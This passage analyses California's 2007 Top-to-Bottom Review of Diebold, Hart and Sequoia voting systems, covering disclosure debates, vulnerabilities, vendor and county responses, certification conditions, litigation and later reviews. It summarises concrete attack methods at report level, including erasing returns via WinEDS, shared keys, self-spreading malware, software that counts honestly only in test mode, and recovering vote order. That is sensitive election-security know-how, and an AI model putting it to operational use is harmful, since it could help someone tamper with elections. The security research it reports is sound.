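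The state gave no reason for the wait in its index, and Blaze wrote on August 2 that the document reviews were still unpublished "for some reason". The simplest explanation is that the state was checking for trade secrets, which would have been reasonable. It was legally responsible for what it released, and both sets of reports drew on confidential material, which for the document teams included vendors' manuals and test laboratories' reports. But the source code teams had already moved the proprietary details into annexes by July 20, so the state only needed to confirm that they had missed nothing, and it is not clear why this took thirteen days.

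Much of the trouble arose because the state had left itself only two weeks to check the reports, publish them, hear objections and decide. If vendors had delivered their code on time, the reviewers might have finished sooner or had longer to work, but finishing sooner would not have guaranteed earlier publication. The contract's 45-day limit protected the reviewers' freedom to speak eventually, but it did not require the state to publish the reports before the hearing, or even before the decision.

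### Did publication help attackers?

A detailed account of how to break into a voting system could help an attacker, and parts of the Sequoia report were very detailed. WinEDS included a tool called the Data Wizard, which copied tables into and out of the database. The reviewers found that any user with permission to open an election could use the tool to erase the returns. They published the steps, including the error messages that appeared, and withheld little more than the names of the tables they had emptied.

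Another chapter describes how an attacker might combine several flaws to change the result of an election. Blaze and colleagues imagine a contest between the Montagues and the Capulets in which the attacker has already replaced the software in some touchscreens. When someone votes for the Capulets, the machine prints the correct choice on the paper record but marks the vote as provisional, which means officials should set it aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. After the voter leaves, the machine prints an extra vote for the Montagues. It then leaves the provisional votes out of its reports. The total still matches the number of people who signed in, and California's routine recount of one percent of the votes would miss the fraud unless it happened to include an altered machine.

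The reviewers answer that serious attackers did not need their help. In their professional opinion, a sophisticated adversary could probably repeat the attacks, and perhaps go further, without free access to the source code. They note that their own resources were quite small compared with what an organised criminal conspiracy might have.

The findings support this. Almost all of Sequoia's cryptographic keys were permanent parts of the software and apparently the same in every jurisdiction, so anyone who obtained a similar machine in another state could extract the keys that protected California's elections. The reviewers had discovered or confirmed several WinEDS flaws just by using the program. Some weaknesses seemed to be the same ones that Alameda County's consultants had reported in 2006. In his August post, Blaze describes most of the flaws as banal and writes that finding ones an attacker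 could exploit was "surprisingly -- and disturbingly -- easy".

But the reviewers had the code, so they could not test how long the same work would have taken without it. Work that eight specialists find easy with the code might be quite hard for someone who has only a second-hand machine. The reviewers' opinion is credible because they knew the systems well, but the report includes no experiment to confirm it.

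It also covers only sophisticated attackers. In an appendix to the report, Blaze and colleagues divide possible attackers into five groups: outsiders, voters, poll workers, election officials and vendor employees. Vendor employees who could already read the code learned little from a published report that left parts out. Outsiders learned a good deal but usually still had to get near the equipment. The report most helped people who already had access but lacked technical knowledge, such as a poll worker who carried a memory cartridge back to the county office or a junior employee with a WinEDS password. It could guide them, even though a criminal organisation might not have needed it.

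In ordinary software security, researchers often compromise by telling the manufacturer first and publishing after it has repaired the flaw. That would have been difficult here. Blaze writes that the systems had to be "re-engineered from the ground up", and his team could not find practical measures that would reliably prevent some of the attacks. If California had waited for repairs, it would have kept the findings secret through the February primary and possibly for years. But slow repairs also meant that attackers could use the published flaws for longer. The state could reduce that danger only by changing how counties stored, carried and used the machines.

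County officials needed to know about the flaws to do this. The reviewers warn that many of the locks, seals and procedures around Sequoia's equipment seem to rest on the assumption that the software is much more secure than it is. An official who believed that the software would detect an altered cartridge had little reason to worry about who carried it. A detailed private warning might have reached election managers, but the new precautions would also depend on poll workers in every county that used the reviewed systems, which was all but a few of California's 58. Even a short list of instructions would have given those workers a fair idea of what was wrong with the machines, and that many people would probably not have kept the secret until the primary.

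## What did the reviewers find, and how much could readers check?

The code reviewers and red teams concluded that one person with brief access to the equipment could probably change votes on any of the three systems. Their public reports explained the flaws well enough for readers to follow the reasoning. But readers had to trust the reviewers about what the code contained, and the reviewers had not read all of it.

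### Shared keys and missing keys

Sequoia's encryption keys were permanent and apparently shared by every jurisdiction, so someone who extracted the right one could forge voter cards and vote repeatedly. Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues add in the red team's report, *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, that replacing the key for the vote records would require changing the software, which would then need certification again. A county that learned of a stolen key could therefore do little before its next election. Wagner quotes the Sequoia code team as saying it "could not find a single instance of correctly used cryptography" that achieved its apparent purpose.

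Hart's machines often exchanged messages without encryption. When a county computer instructed a voting machine to overwrite its software, the machine did so without checking that the instruction was genuine. Hart did protect the memory cards that carried ballots and results with a cryptographic key, but each county used a single key, and the polling place machines stored it insecurely. According to Inguva and colleagues, someone who broke into one machine could forge results for any machine in that county.

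### Unchecked data

Ballots and results travelled between the county office and the polling places on cards, cartridges and cables. Software should check such data before using it, because someone may have altered it on the way. All three vendors' programs often failed to do this, so an attacker could prepare data that made a program run the attacker's instructions.

The Sequoia red team built a cartridge that replaced the software on the Edge, Sequoia's touchscreen machine, without any visible sign when someone loaded it to set up an election. County staff tested each Edge before an election by switching it to a special mode, which the false software could detect. The software could then count correctly during the test and miscount the real votes, so a successful test was only weak evidence that the machine would count accurately in the election.

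The team also found that the Edge contained a small programming language, although the 2002 federal standards prohibited such languages except under special security provisions. One of its commands could reset the machine's running total of all votes ever cast. Sequoia's representatives had told the team that this counter was tamper-proof.

Some of Hart's worst weaknesses were features that worked as intended. Hart gave polling place machines a connection so that county staff could update them, but anyone who could reach the connection could use it. Inguva and colleagues concluded that a malicious poll worker could potentially take over every machine in a precinct, and that a voter could potentially take over one or more through the cables that linked them.

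### Ballots that were not secret

Diebold's touchscreen machine still stored votes in the order people cast them, and it added the time to each record. Hart's machine shuffled its records, but its audit log listed a short number calculated from each vote record in chronological order. An official could match these numbers to the records and recover the original sequence.

In both systems, a corrupt official who also knew the order of the voters could check whether bribed or threatened voters had voted as told. In Hart's system, a voter with temporary access to a machine could also extract all the votes cast on it so far. Wagner's slides list only Diebold and Hart under this heading.

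### From one machine to a county

An attacker who can alter one machine can usually steal only the votes cast on it. The reviewers were more worried about malicious software that could copy itself to other machines. *You Go to Elections with the Voting System You Have* (Halderman, Rescorla and colleagues, 2008) traces this danger to the movement of data from the county office to the polling places and back. All four authors had been code reviewers in California, on the Diebold and Hart teams.

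| System | How malicious software could spread | What the reviewers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold | From a memory card to the county's computers on election night, then onto the cards for the next election | Wagner's slides describe the steps but mention no test |
| Hart | From a voting machine to the county computer used to service it, then to every machine connected to that computer | The code team tested some steps but had no time to test the whole attack |
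| Sequoia | From a USB stick to the county's computer, then by cartridge to the touchscreen machines | The red team built and tested this attack |

The Sequoia attack began at the county office, so it did not show that one polling place machine could infect the rest. Blaze and colleagues thought such spread might be possible "under some configurations and conditions". Wagner's slides say without qualification that all three systems let malicious code spread like a virus, which goes a little further than the Sequoia report.

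Counties would have found an infection hard to detect and even harder to remove. Halderman and colleagues explain that malicious software can imitate the genuine program whenever someone inspects the machine from outside, so the only safe check is to examine the memory directly, which often means taking the machine apart. The malicious software can also block attempts to replace it.

Inguva and colleagues write that a manual check of the paper records would defend against some attacks on Hart's system. The Sequoia red team, however, designed malicious software that changed the vote before printing the paper copy. If the voter noticed, the machine allowed a correction and then stopped changing votes for a while. If most voters did not look at the printout, a later hand count would match the false total.

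### How much code could eight people read?

The Sequoia team's estimate of 100 lines an hour puts an upper limit on how much code its eight members could have read in the 43 days they had it:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to read everything | 800,000 lines ÷ 100 lines an hour | 8,000 hours |
| Time available | 8 people × 8 hours × 43 days | 2,752 hours |
| Code they could read in that time | 2,752 hours × 100 lines | 275,200 lines |
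| Share of the whole | 275,200 ÷ 800,000 | About 34% |

The team could have read even this third only if all eight people had read for eight hours every day, weekends included, and done nothing else, but they also ran experiments and wrote a long report. They estimated that the whole code would take them more than a year, which for eight people means no more than about four hours of reading each per working day. At that pace they would have covered roughly an eighth of the code in the time they had. They wrote that they had inspected only "a small fraction" of the code.

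The reviewers could also miss flaws in code they had read. They wrote that, by industry standards, a manual review that found half of all the problems would be very good. They used a program called Fortify to search parts of the code automatically, but such tools raise many false alarms, detect few kinds of security error and do not work with every programming language. Sequoia's programmers had used at least seven languages.

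According to Blaze, Sequoia's codebase was the largest of the three. The other teams had less code to read but also fewer people, and Hart's four reviewers received their code about a week later than the Sequoia team did. It is unclear whether either team covered a larger share of its code than the Sequoia team.

### Why partial coverage was enough to show insecurity

The Sequoia team tested the claim that the system was secure against tampering, rather than trying to list every flaw. One practical attack refutes that claim, even if the reviewers have left much of the code unread. After that, the team saw little reason to keep looking for flaws, because an attacker with three ways to change a result can do about as much damage as one with thirty.

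The reviewers could not have shown that the system was secure, because they would have had to rule out every serious attack and had read only a third of the code. Even a complete reading would not have been enough, because careful reviewers miss many errors. If the eight specialists had found nothing in six weeks, that would have been worth knowing, but Bowen could not have treated it as proof that the system was safe.

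Sequoia's system had already passed one such review. In 2006, the consultancy Pacific Design Engineering examined it for Alameda County and called it "inherently secure", partly because, according to Vigna and colleagues, the Edge had no publicly available operating system for an attacker to study. Less than a year later, the red team copied the software out of an Edge and analysed it. The private operating system was simpler than a standard one, which made the attack easier to write. The consultants were wrong to think that a private operating system would keep attackers out, although the two studies tested slightly different things, since the consultants also relied on the county's safeguards and the red team deliberately ignored them.

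Diebold's code is a milder example. In 2003, Kohno and colleagues found no glaring buffer overflows in the leaked version. The 2007 reviewers found buffer overflows in the code that read memory cards. They had a newer version and more of the system, so the earlier team may not have missed anything. Either way, the 2003 result wasn't reliable evidence about the software that California was using.

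Even if Sequoia had corrected every flaw in the report, the unread code might still have contained others. Blaze therefore argues for designs that stay secure even when some bugs remain. CTVotersCount's *Diebold Source Code*, a post on a Connecticut voting website, quotes the Diebold team's comparison of that company's software to "an ocean liner without watertight doors", meaning that a breach anywhere could spread to the rest.

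Reviewers who read only part of the code may also occasionally report an attack that would fail, because the faulty line they found is protected by a safeguard in code nobody read. This mistake is less likely with a design flaw, such as a key shared by every machine. The best way to check an attack that depends on a few lines of code is to try it on a real machine.

### Did counties use the same software?

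The Sequoia code team had not compared the code it reviewed with the programs in county machines, so readers could not be sure that its findings applied to those machines.

The Sequoia red team partly filled this gap because it attacked working machines with compiled software already installed, so its attacks could not have been mistakes in reading the code. But Sequoia had supplied and set up those machines, and the red team's report does not identify who "confirmed" that the setup was representative of real use. No team took a machine from a county warehouse and compared its software with the reviewed version.

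Hoke and Kettyle (2007), in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, found numerous differences between the system Diebold had supplied for the review and the one California had certified, including an uncertified component and largely disabled security settings. An attack that relied on a disabled setting might have failed in a county that had configured its system properly. But if Diebold had supplied counties with the same settings, they were running a system the state had never approved. The reviewers did not visit county offices, so they could not tell which settings the counties used.

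The Diebold code team also had an incomplete copy of the software. CTVotersCount quotes the team as saying it had never received several components that the system used.

These gaps matter more for some findings than for others. A vendor can correct a single programming error in the next version, so a reader would need to know exactly which version a county used. Adding encryption to a system designed without it would take much more work, and the change would probably be obvious. Diebold could still raise its 2003 objection that critics had studied the wrong version, but that objection was weaker against flaws in the basic design.

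### What readers could check

Readers without the code and the private annex could not confirm the reviewers' claims about particular lines of code. Even an expert such as Avi Rubin relied on the reviewers' words on the day the code reports came out. In *California source code study results*, Rubin (2007) quoted their executive summaries and concluded that the reports should end the use of these machines.

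Readers could at least distinguish what the reviewers had done from what they expected would work, although readers had to take the reviewers' word for both. Vigna and colleagues built and tested seven ways to attack an election, and put an eighth in a separate section because they had not tried it. Inguva and colleagues said that they had not tested the countywide attack on Hart from start to finish.

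The best public evidence came from the red teams. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) states that they compromised all three systems, in tests that did not assume any of the precautions a county might take. Vendors called these conditions unrealistic. Campus Technology's *UC Davis Concludes E-Voting Systems Hackable* (2007) reports that the testers overwrote the built-in software in all three. A person with a similar machine could in principle have repeated some of this work without source code, such as confirming that the seals on an Edge were easy to bypass or that a few screws gave access to other equipment. However, few members of the public could obtain a machine, and some counties' purchase contracts prohibited analysis.

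The Sequoia red team also says that its attacks did not require the source code, which supports the code reviewers' opinion that a capable attacker could succeed without it. But the two Sequoia teams consulted each other often, and Vigna and colleagues do not say which flaws they found alone and which the code reviewers pointed out. Their tests are therefore good evidence that the attacks worked, but weaker evidence that an outsider would have found them in four weeks.

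The document reviews let outsiders judge for the first time how carefully the federal laboratories tested voting systems. Hoke and Kettyle found Wyle's reports on Diebold's hardware reasonably thorough, but CIBER, which was responsible for the software, had submitted only 16 pages. Its reports gave too little detail about methods and results for a reader to judge whether the system met the standards. This helps explain how systems with serious flaws could be certified.

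The same reviewers found that Diebold had given CIBER much stricter security policies than it printed in its customer manuals. County officials had those manuals, so they could check at least that half of the comparison. The review also had weaknesses. Nearly 1,000 pages of technical documents that Diebold had submitted for federal testing arrived on July 13, the day the team was supposed to finish its analysis, and the team had one week to work through them. The team never saw the machines' operating logs or the problem reports that counties had sent to Diebold, which might have shown how the system performed in real elections.

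All three code reports found many serious vulnerabilities, and this agreement impressed outside readers. CITP's *More California E-Voting Reports Released; More Bad News*, published by a research center at Princeton, noted the agreement and judged that a virus could probably infect any of the systems and that an attacker could penetrate the central counting computers without great effort. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the Diebold code team was also based at Princeton, the same two professors supervised all the teams, and a single red team tested both Diebold and Hart. The code teams also studied different products, so their reports could show that poor security was common among vendors but could not confirm each other's accounts of particular flaws.

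The findings about Diebold's system had the strongest independent support. None of the six people who read its code for California had worked on the 2003 study of the leaked files, and the two groups worked under completely different terms. Both reported the flaw in how stored votes were ordered, for example. According to the passages that CTVotersCount quotes, the California team acknowledged that earlier studies had already identified many of the weaknesses it described. Readers who could not see the 2007 code could still compare the new report with those studies. Halderman and colleagues report that Ohio's later review also found ways for malicious code to spread, which gave readers further evidence.

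## How did vendors, counties and the state respond?

The three vendors made their main public reply at Bowen's hearing on July 30, 2007, where they said the reviewers' attacks would fail in a real election. Nearly all the county officials who spoke also criticised the review. Four days later Bowen restricted the machines but let counties keep using them, as Lawrence reported in *Calif. tightens voting machine standards*. Four counties then challenged one of her conditions in court.

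### Complaints about the tests

Each vendor had 30 minutes to speak at the hearing. Emily Levy, an activist who testified against the machines that day, published her notes as *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems* (2007). By her account, Diebold's representative, Rob Norcross, said the company had received the report on Friday, the day the state published it, which would have left only a weekend to prepare. Levy thought he also mentioned a private part of the report that Diebold had not yet read. If she heard correctly, vendors received their own annexes.

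All three vendors complained that the reviewers had much better access than a real attacker would. Steven Bennett, a sales executive at Sequoia, called the review "an unrealistic worst-case scenario evaluation" by experts with "unfettered access to the machines and software over several weeks" (Yamamura, Sacramento Bee, 2007). The vendors particularly objected that the state had given testers access cards with secret codes that election officials normally protect.

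Norcross read out a statement in which his colleague Kathy Rogers argued that any voting system is vulnerable in a laboratory (Harmon, 2007, *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review*). Hart InterCivic (2007) asked in a written statement for a realistic "threat model", a description of who might attack an election, why, and what safeguards they would face.

Bishop told the hearing that people had compared the tests to handing someone your car keys and inviting them to steal the car. He thought it was more useful to ask how a thief could take the car after stealing the keys, or without them. He added that a couple of the attacks took significant expertise to devise but very little to carry out. An expert could therefore design one for a poll worker to carry out. Blaze wrote that the red teams had not "cheated" and that the machines' built-in protections "simply don't work properly".

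The vendors were right that the review did not estimate how likely an attack was. But the complaint about access did little to rebut the Sequoia red team's findings, because the team said its attacks did not require the source code.

### Would county procedures have stopped the attacks?

Lawrence reported that Sequoia said none of the attacks was "capable of success", because the paper trail and a proper audit would prevent or detect them all. Bennett went through the findings one by one. For example, he said officials could prevent an attack that used a yellow button on the touchscreen machine by disabling the button, sealing it or putting the machine where poll workers could watch it. He also said California's practice of testing sample machines on election day would catch software that worked correctly only in ordinary tests.

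Hart's main example was that its system stored each vote record in three separate places. An attacker would have to change all three in the same way, and the paper record as well.

These safeguards had weaknesses. Bishop said his testers had bypassed Sequoia's seals. Hart's three copies would protect votes from later editing, but an attacker's replacement software could write the same false vote three times. The paper record would expose this only if voters checked it. Bennett insisted that they did. Lowell Finley, Bowen's deputy, then asked about a videotape of Nevada voters using Sequoia's printers in 2004, and said California election officials had agreed that a significant number of them did not look at the paper. Bennett knew about the tape but not about the officials' view.

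The vendors' objection about scope had some merit, because the reviewers had not examined county procedures. Bishop said they lacked the time and that each of the 58 counties had its own procedures. Bowen accepted that existing precautions might already protect against some of the flaws. She compared the review to a roofer inspecting the whole roof without the buckets and tarps, after which the owner decides whether to patch it, replace it or move.

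As a result, the review could not show whether a particular county would have stopped a particular attack. Sequoia's confidence was also untested, since in the accounts of the hearing Bennett lists precautions but does not mention testing them. Jim Soper, a software consultant and activist, said Alameda County's supervisors had approved a red team test but the registrar had stopped it.

Kim Alexander, president of the nonprofit California Voter Foundation, argued that security should not depend on local procedures. She wrote in *California voting machines decertified* (2007) that a statewide election involves 25,000 precincts and more than 100,000 poll workers, and that nobody can check that all of them follow the rules. Blaze expected officials to try stricter procedures but doubted that they would be enough, writing that "there's just not a lot to work with".

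Secrecy made this argument harder to settle. When a member of Bowen's panel asked which attacks would affect one machine and which would affect many, Bishop said he could not answer without discussing unpublished findings. This was probably the most important question for a county deciding how to protect its equipment. Ann Barnett, Kern County's registrar, called the problem a catch-22. Officials were supposed to respond to the reports, but the state had withheld the details they needed, a decision she agreed with.

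### Newer software

Diebold objected that the reviewers had tested an old version. Its upgraded software had federal approval but not yet California's. When the panel asked how different the results would have been with the new version, Norcross replied, "Personally, I'm not sure." Sequoia said newer products addressed many of the flaws, though it could not guarantee they addressed all of them. It suggested that worried officials consider buying updated machines.

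This reply was a significant concession, because California's counties were still using the older versions. There was also some evidence against it. Alexander reports that Florida State University researchers examined Diebold's latest version that summer, found numerous problems and recommended that Florida not certify it.

### The charge of bias

Before the review, county officials and Sequoia had questioned the choice of experts. At the hearing, the vendors said less about the choice. Diebold praised its "cordial and professional relationship" with the team. Hart welcomed advice from independent reviewers but complained that the red team had made errors and ignored the strengths of Hart's system.

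One error Hart alleged concerned an attack in which a device forced the system to issue extra voting access codes. Hart said the system would not activate the codes until it had printed them, and the printing would alert a poll worker. This claim is more useful than a complaint about motives because someone can test it. Hart asked the state to resolve such points before it acted, but Bowen had only four days left.

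The harshest comment came from Stephen Weir, Contra Costa County's registrar and president of the clerks' association, who said that the review had "more to do with headlines" than with science.

### The counties' objections

Between 25 and 30 county election officials attended. Freddie Oakley of Yolo County supported the review and compared it to a medical checkup after age 50. Most of the others who spoke criticised the review.

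Weir said he had supported the idea until California moved its primary to February, which left too little time to do the work methodically. Bowen called the short testing period her greatest regret. Deborah Seiler of San Diego County, who had sold voting machines for Diebold and Sequoia, pointed out that California used nine voting systems and the reviewers had tested only three. She was reasonably concerned that if Bowen restricted those three, counties might turn to others with worse flaws that nobody had found. Seiler also said the reviewers had found no malicious code, but this meant little because Bowen had explained that morning that they had not been asked to look for any.

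Darrell Forslin of Trinity County feared that precautions against the known flaws would not be enough, because the testers believed they would have found more flaws with more time.

Officials also resented being excluded from the review. Bowen answered them in a conference call on September 19, according to CACEO's notes. She said that the reviewers had signed nondisclosure agreements, and that she could not have a registrar sign one to review another vendor's software. She added that she had kept herself out of the technical work as well. Weir replied, "Didn't need to." A registrar could indeed have advised the reviewers on seals, storage and poll worker training without reading any code. The state had also offered county observers the same nondisclosure agreement.

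### The decisions of August 3

Bowen withdrew approval of the three reviewed systems and immediately approved them again with conditions. The new terms differed by type of equipment:

| Equipment | Terms for the February 2008 primary |
|---|---|
| Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens | One per polling place, with a hand count of every vote cast on them |
| Hart electronic voting machines | No limit on numbers, but extra security measures and audits |
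| Optical scanners in the reviewed systems | Full use if vendors and counties took security precautions |
| ES&S InkaVote Plus | No approval until the state had reviewed it |

Each approval came with about 40 conditions. Counties had to reinstall the voting software from a copy supplied by the federal testing laboratory or Bowen's office, and they could not connect the machines to a modem or wireless network. Vendors had 45 days to submit a security plan. Bowen also said she would require larger hand counts in close contests.

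The code reviews alone do not explain why Hart received better terms than the other two vendors. Hart's system could let a poll worker take over a whole precinct, a problem at least as serious as many of the findings against the others.

Under the six-month notice rule, the main restrictions would not take effect before that November's local elections, so Santa Clara County still planned to use its touchscreens, even though their weaknesses were now public.

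In *Voting-machine costs add up*, Lohse of the San Jose Mercury News reported that the 21 counties with Diebold or Sequoia touchscreens now had to have most of their voters use paper. Santa Clara's registrar, Jesse Durazo, thought this could cost his county up to $500,000. He wanted two more optical scanners at $100,000 each, about 140,000 extra ballots and workers to count around the clock for three days. Weir put the minimum cost of new scanners at $35 million statewide. Many counties had already spent their federal money on the touchscreens.

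Bowen's spokeswoman answered that more than 75 percent of California voters already used paper ballots. That made the change look manageable statewide, but it did little to help a county that had bought touchscreens for nearly everyone. San Mateo, which used Hart's machines, had much less to do, and its chief elections officer said he was breathing "a sigh of relief".

### Revising the conditions

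Some conditions did not fit how counties ran elections. For example, Bowen had required at least five people to vote on each touchscreen, so that nobody could work out how a lone voter had voted, but in some precincts nobody ever chose the touchscreen. Officials from Sonoma and Humboldt said on the September call that they copied touchscreen votes onto paper ballots at the county office and counted them with the rest. Bowen said this was the first time anyone had raised the issue with her.

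She planned about a dozen changes, including dropping the five-voter rule where nobody had used the machine and letting each polling place keep a spare touchscreen. One change corrected "write-only" storage media in the original order to "write-once".

The longest argument was about overnight storage. Poll workers often took machines home before an election, and Bowen wanted two people present whenever anyone handled the equipment. Gail Pellerin of Santa Cruz County asked whether a poll worker could take a sealed machine home alone, and Bowen was not certain that a seal would be enough. She accepted that counties could not deliver every machine on election morning, especially if it snowed, and would have to store some elsewhere overnight. But she reminded the officials that the reviewers had easily bypassed the seals. She was interested in Placer County's idea of sealing each machine in a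 bag that would show signs of tampering.

These problems support the registrars' complaint that the state should have consulted them earlier. A few county officials could have pointed out the problems before August 3 without seeing any source code. The California Secretary of State issued revised orders for Diebold and Sequoia on October 25 and for Hart on December 6.

Bowen also partly addressed Seiler's objection about systems the reviewers had not tested. In a December order on ES&S's optical scanners, Bowen (2007) noted that the scanners could lose votes if staff calibrated them imprecisely or voters used light ink. She imposed more requirements, as the scanners' 2005 approval allowed her to do.

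### The counties go to court

The October 25 orders referred to a separate document on hand counts. California law already required counties to hand count the ballots from one percent of randomly chosen precincts. Bowen now required ten percent in any contest with a margin below half a percentage point.

San Diego County and Seiler sued in December, and Kern, Riverside and San Bernardino joined them. They argued that Bowen lacked the power to order the larger counts, and that even if she had it, she should have followed the state's procedure for making regulations. They did not ask the court to decide whether the reviewers' findings were correct. A trial judge rejected both arguments in January 2008, in time for the rule to apply to the February primary.

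In August, the appeal court ruled in *County of San Diego v. Bowen*. Justice Irion (2008) held that Bowen could require more than the one percent count as a condition of using a voting system, because one percent was a legal minimum and nothing in the law prevented her from requiring more. But the court also held that the new rule was a regulation because it applied to almost every county. Bowen should therefore have published a draft with reasons, invited comments and answered them in writing. The rule was void because she had not done so. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

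Irion distinguished this rule from decisions about particular machines. She wrote that the court would "readily accept" that withdrawing approval from a specific system over doubts about its reliability is not a regulation. A federal court had reached the same conclusion in 2004, when an earlier Secretary of State withdrew approval of touchscreens. Bowen could therefore act quickly on a review of one product, but a general rule based on the same review needed months of public procedure.

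The ruling came about two months before the 2008 presidential election. Bowen reissued the counting requirement as an emergency regulation on October 20, when people were already voting by mail. Santa Barbara County said it spent $250,126 on the extra counting, partly because one close state senate contest covered 253 of its 318 precincts. The county had to rent a hall and a truck, hire more workers and arrange for the sheriff to guard the ballots.

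Bowen's 2007 document had made vendors responsible for the cost of the larger counts. *10% Hand Count in Close Races Overturned* (St John, 2008) reports that Seiler mentioned this too. On the September 2007 call, Candace Grubbs of Butte County had predicted that the state would end up paying for Bowen's conditions because they amounted to a mandate. Bowen replied that they were only conditions of certification. In 2014 the Commission on State Mandates ruled in *Post Election Manual Tally (PEMT)* that the emergency regulation, at least, was a mandate, and that counties could claim their costs for the November 2008 election.

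### Were the flaws repaired?

Vendors left some flaws unrepaired for years. Diebold's machines still recorded the order of votes in 2007, four years after Kohno and colleagues reported the flaw. Public criticism alone had not persuaded the company to fix it in the version California used.

Certification could also delay repairs. Diebold told the hearing that it had written newer software to deal with what it called "low-risk issues" from a 2006 Berkeley study, but California had not yet certified that software. Sequoia's next version was still in federal testing in September 2007, and Finley expected it to reach California in the spring or summer of 2008, too late for the February primary. Counties had to use the same flawed software under stricter rules.

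Bowen said on the September call that full approval would probably require new versions with the known flaws corrected. She said an accurate touchscreen count in one close election would not be enough, because it would not show that the machines were secure. She revised Sequoia's conditional approval again on October 1, 2009, so its system was still under special conditions more than two years after the review.

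The evidence shows that California changed how counties used the machines much faster than vendors changed the machines themselves. It does not show which of the 2007 flaws the vendors eventually corrected. To find out, someone would have to review each system again and check the old findings one by one.

### Code review becomes routine

California continued to commission source code reviews. By September 2007 it was putting a new Diebold system, designed for Los Angeles County, through a red team test and a source code review before deciding whether to certify it. The state had more leverage than in the 2007 review because counties did not yet depend on the product.

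*Source Code Review ES&S Unity v 3.4.1.0 Voting System* (Hill, 2016) is a later example. Hill was one of eight consultants from atsec, the laboratory that had reviewed InkaVote Plus. The state had planned to test an earlier Unity system in 2007. The 2016 version used paper ballots, scanners and a ballot-marking device, and the state wanted to know whether it was suitable for California.

The consultants recorded 26 issues in the code and documents, and rated six as medium severity and none as critical. They also searched public databases and found 22 known, potentially exploitable vulnerabilities in the system or the commercial products it relied on. The code still contained weak passwords, including one with only three characters, and passwords written directly into the program. In 2008 atsec had found similar, though not identical, problems in the system.

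The method addressed some of the complaints from 2007. The contract included a threat model, as Hart had wanted, and where possible the consultants stated whether an attack would require the access of a voter, a poll worker, an election official or a vendor's employee. They rated severity partly by the time, knowledge and resources an attacker would need. But they did not attempt any of the attacks. They also examined only samples of each type of weakness, not every instance, so a low number of findings does not mean that the rest of the code was sound.

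The published report includes a history of its drafts. Hill completed the first on March 29, 2016. The second, nine days later, added "client edits", and three more followed in response to further comments before the public version of November 10. The history does not identify the client, which could be either the state or Freeman, Craft, McGregor Group, the contractor that had hired atsec. Readers can see that someone outside the review team had a chance to change the text, but not what that person changed.

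## How did other state-commissioned reviews handle publication?

In 2006 and 2007, California, Florida and Ohio commissioned four other reviews in which outside experts read vendors' secret code. Each time the reviewers wrote a public report and a private annex, as in California's Top-to-Bottom Review. But the states asked very different questions, and in Florida the question determined which flaws the public could read about.

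### California's AccuBasic review

Diebold's scanners and touchscreens stored votes on removable memory cards. The cards also held short programs that printed each machine's totals. These programs were written in a Diebold language called AccuBasic and run by software called an interpreter. The testing laboratories had not examined the programs thoroughly. Harri Hursti then showed in Leon County, Florida, that someone who altered a scanner's card could change the result without any password.

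The California Secretary of State's office asked experts from its technical advisory board what an attacker could do with an altered card and how officials could prevent it. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) gave their answer in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* on February 14, 2006. They had the scanner and touchscreen code for about four weeks, but no manuals, no working machine and no code for Diebold's central counting computer. Three team members read every line of the scanner's interpreter, then ran Fortify's code-checking program on it. The team disclosed that Wagner and Bishop sat on Fortify's technical advisory board.

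The reviewers confirmed that Hursti's attack worked. They also found 16 bugs in the scanner's interpreter, some of which could give an attacker complete control of the machine. Most of these bugs were also in the touchscreen. A digital signature on the touchscreen's card should have blocked the attack, but every machine came with the same default signing key. A "famous research paper", almost certainly the 2003 study of Diebold's leaked code, had printed that key two and a half years earlier.

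The public report gave the number of bugs, their general types, what an attacker could gain from them and how officials could protect the cards. A confidential companion report gave the file names and line numbers and explained how to exploit each bug. Wagner and colleagues said it was confidential because it contained Diebold's proprietary information and described attacks in detail.

They called the problems "manageable" because a programmer could fix all the bugs in a few hours by changing a couple of lines for each. That judgment covered only the code connected with the memory cards. Wagner and Bishop's teams reached a much harsher conclusion when they examined whole systems in 2007.

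### The disputed race in Sarasota County

In November 2006, Sarasota County's touchscreens recorded about 18,000 ballots with no choice in the congressional race between Vern Buchanan and Christine Jennings. These "undervotes" made up more than 13 percent of the total, three to ten times the average in other races. On December 15, the Florida Department of State commissioned Florida State University to find out whether the software in the county's ES&S iVotronic machines had caused them.

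Florida could get the code without waiting for the vendor because its law requires county election supervisors to file copies of their voting software with the Department, which may review any county's system at any time. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) lists no amendment to this section after 2005, so the rule already applied by the time of the review. The statement of work, Florida State University's *Software Review and Security Analysis for ES&S iVotronic Voting Machine Firmware* (2006), made the university the Department's agent in using these powers. The reviewers received the code on the day the university signed.

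Five of the team's eight members worked at Florida State. The others were Bishop, Wagner and Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University, who had examined voting systems for six states. ES&S sent two developers to answer questions for a day and a half, and offered equipment for building demonstration attacks, which the team declined. In California a few months later, ES&S delivered its code almost four weeks after the review had begun. The company may have cooperated more in Florida partly because the findings there could clear it of blame for one election, while the California reviewers were looking for any serious flaw.

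Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues (2007), in *Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic*, concluded unanimously that the machine's built-in software had not caused or contributed to the undervotes. They listed every cause they could think of and tried to rule out each one. For example, an outside study had found that machines with more undervotes also tended to log the message "Invalid Vote PEB". A PEB is a cartridge that poll workers used to start each voting session. The reviewers traced the message to poll workers' actions and a bug that did not affect votes.

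This negative result was more credible because Florida's reviewers only had to rule out flaws that would produce one pattern of missing votes. They could also use evidence from outside the code, such as the lack of similar undervotes in other places that used the same machine. California's reviewers had a broader question and could not have shown that a system had no serious flaws.

### What the Sarasota question kept private

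The statement of work made it the review's "sole purpose" to find flaws that might have contributed to the undervotes. It also required the reviewers to keep some of their other discoveries confidential. They put these in three private appendices:

| Appendix | Subject | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| E | Flaws with no bearing on the undervotes | Proprietary information and irrelevance |
| F | The "Invalid Vote PEB" messages | Proprietary information |
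| G | How the machine kept stored votes anonymous | Irrelevance |

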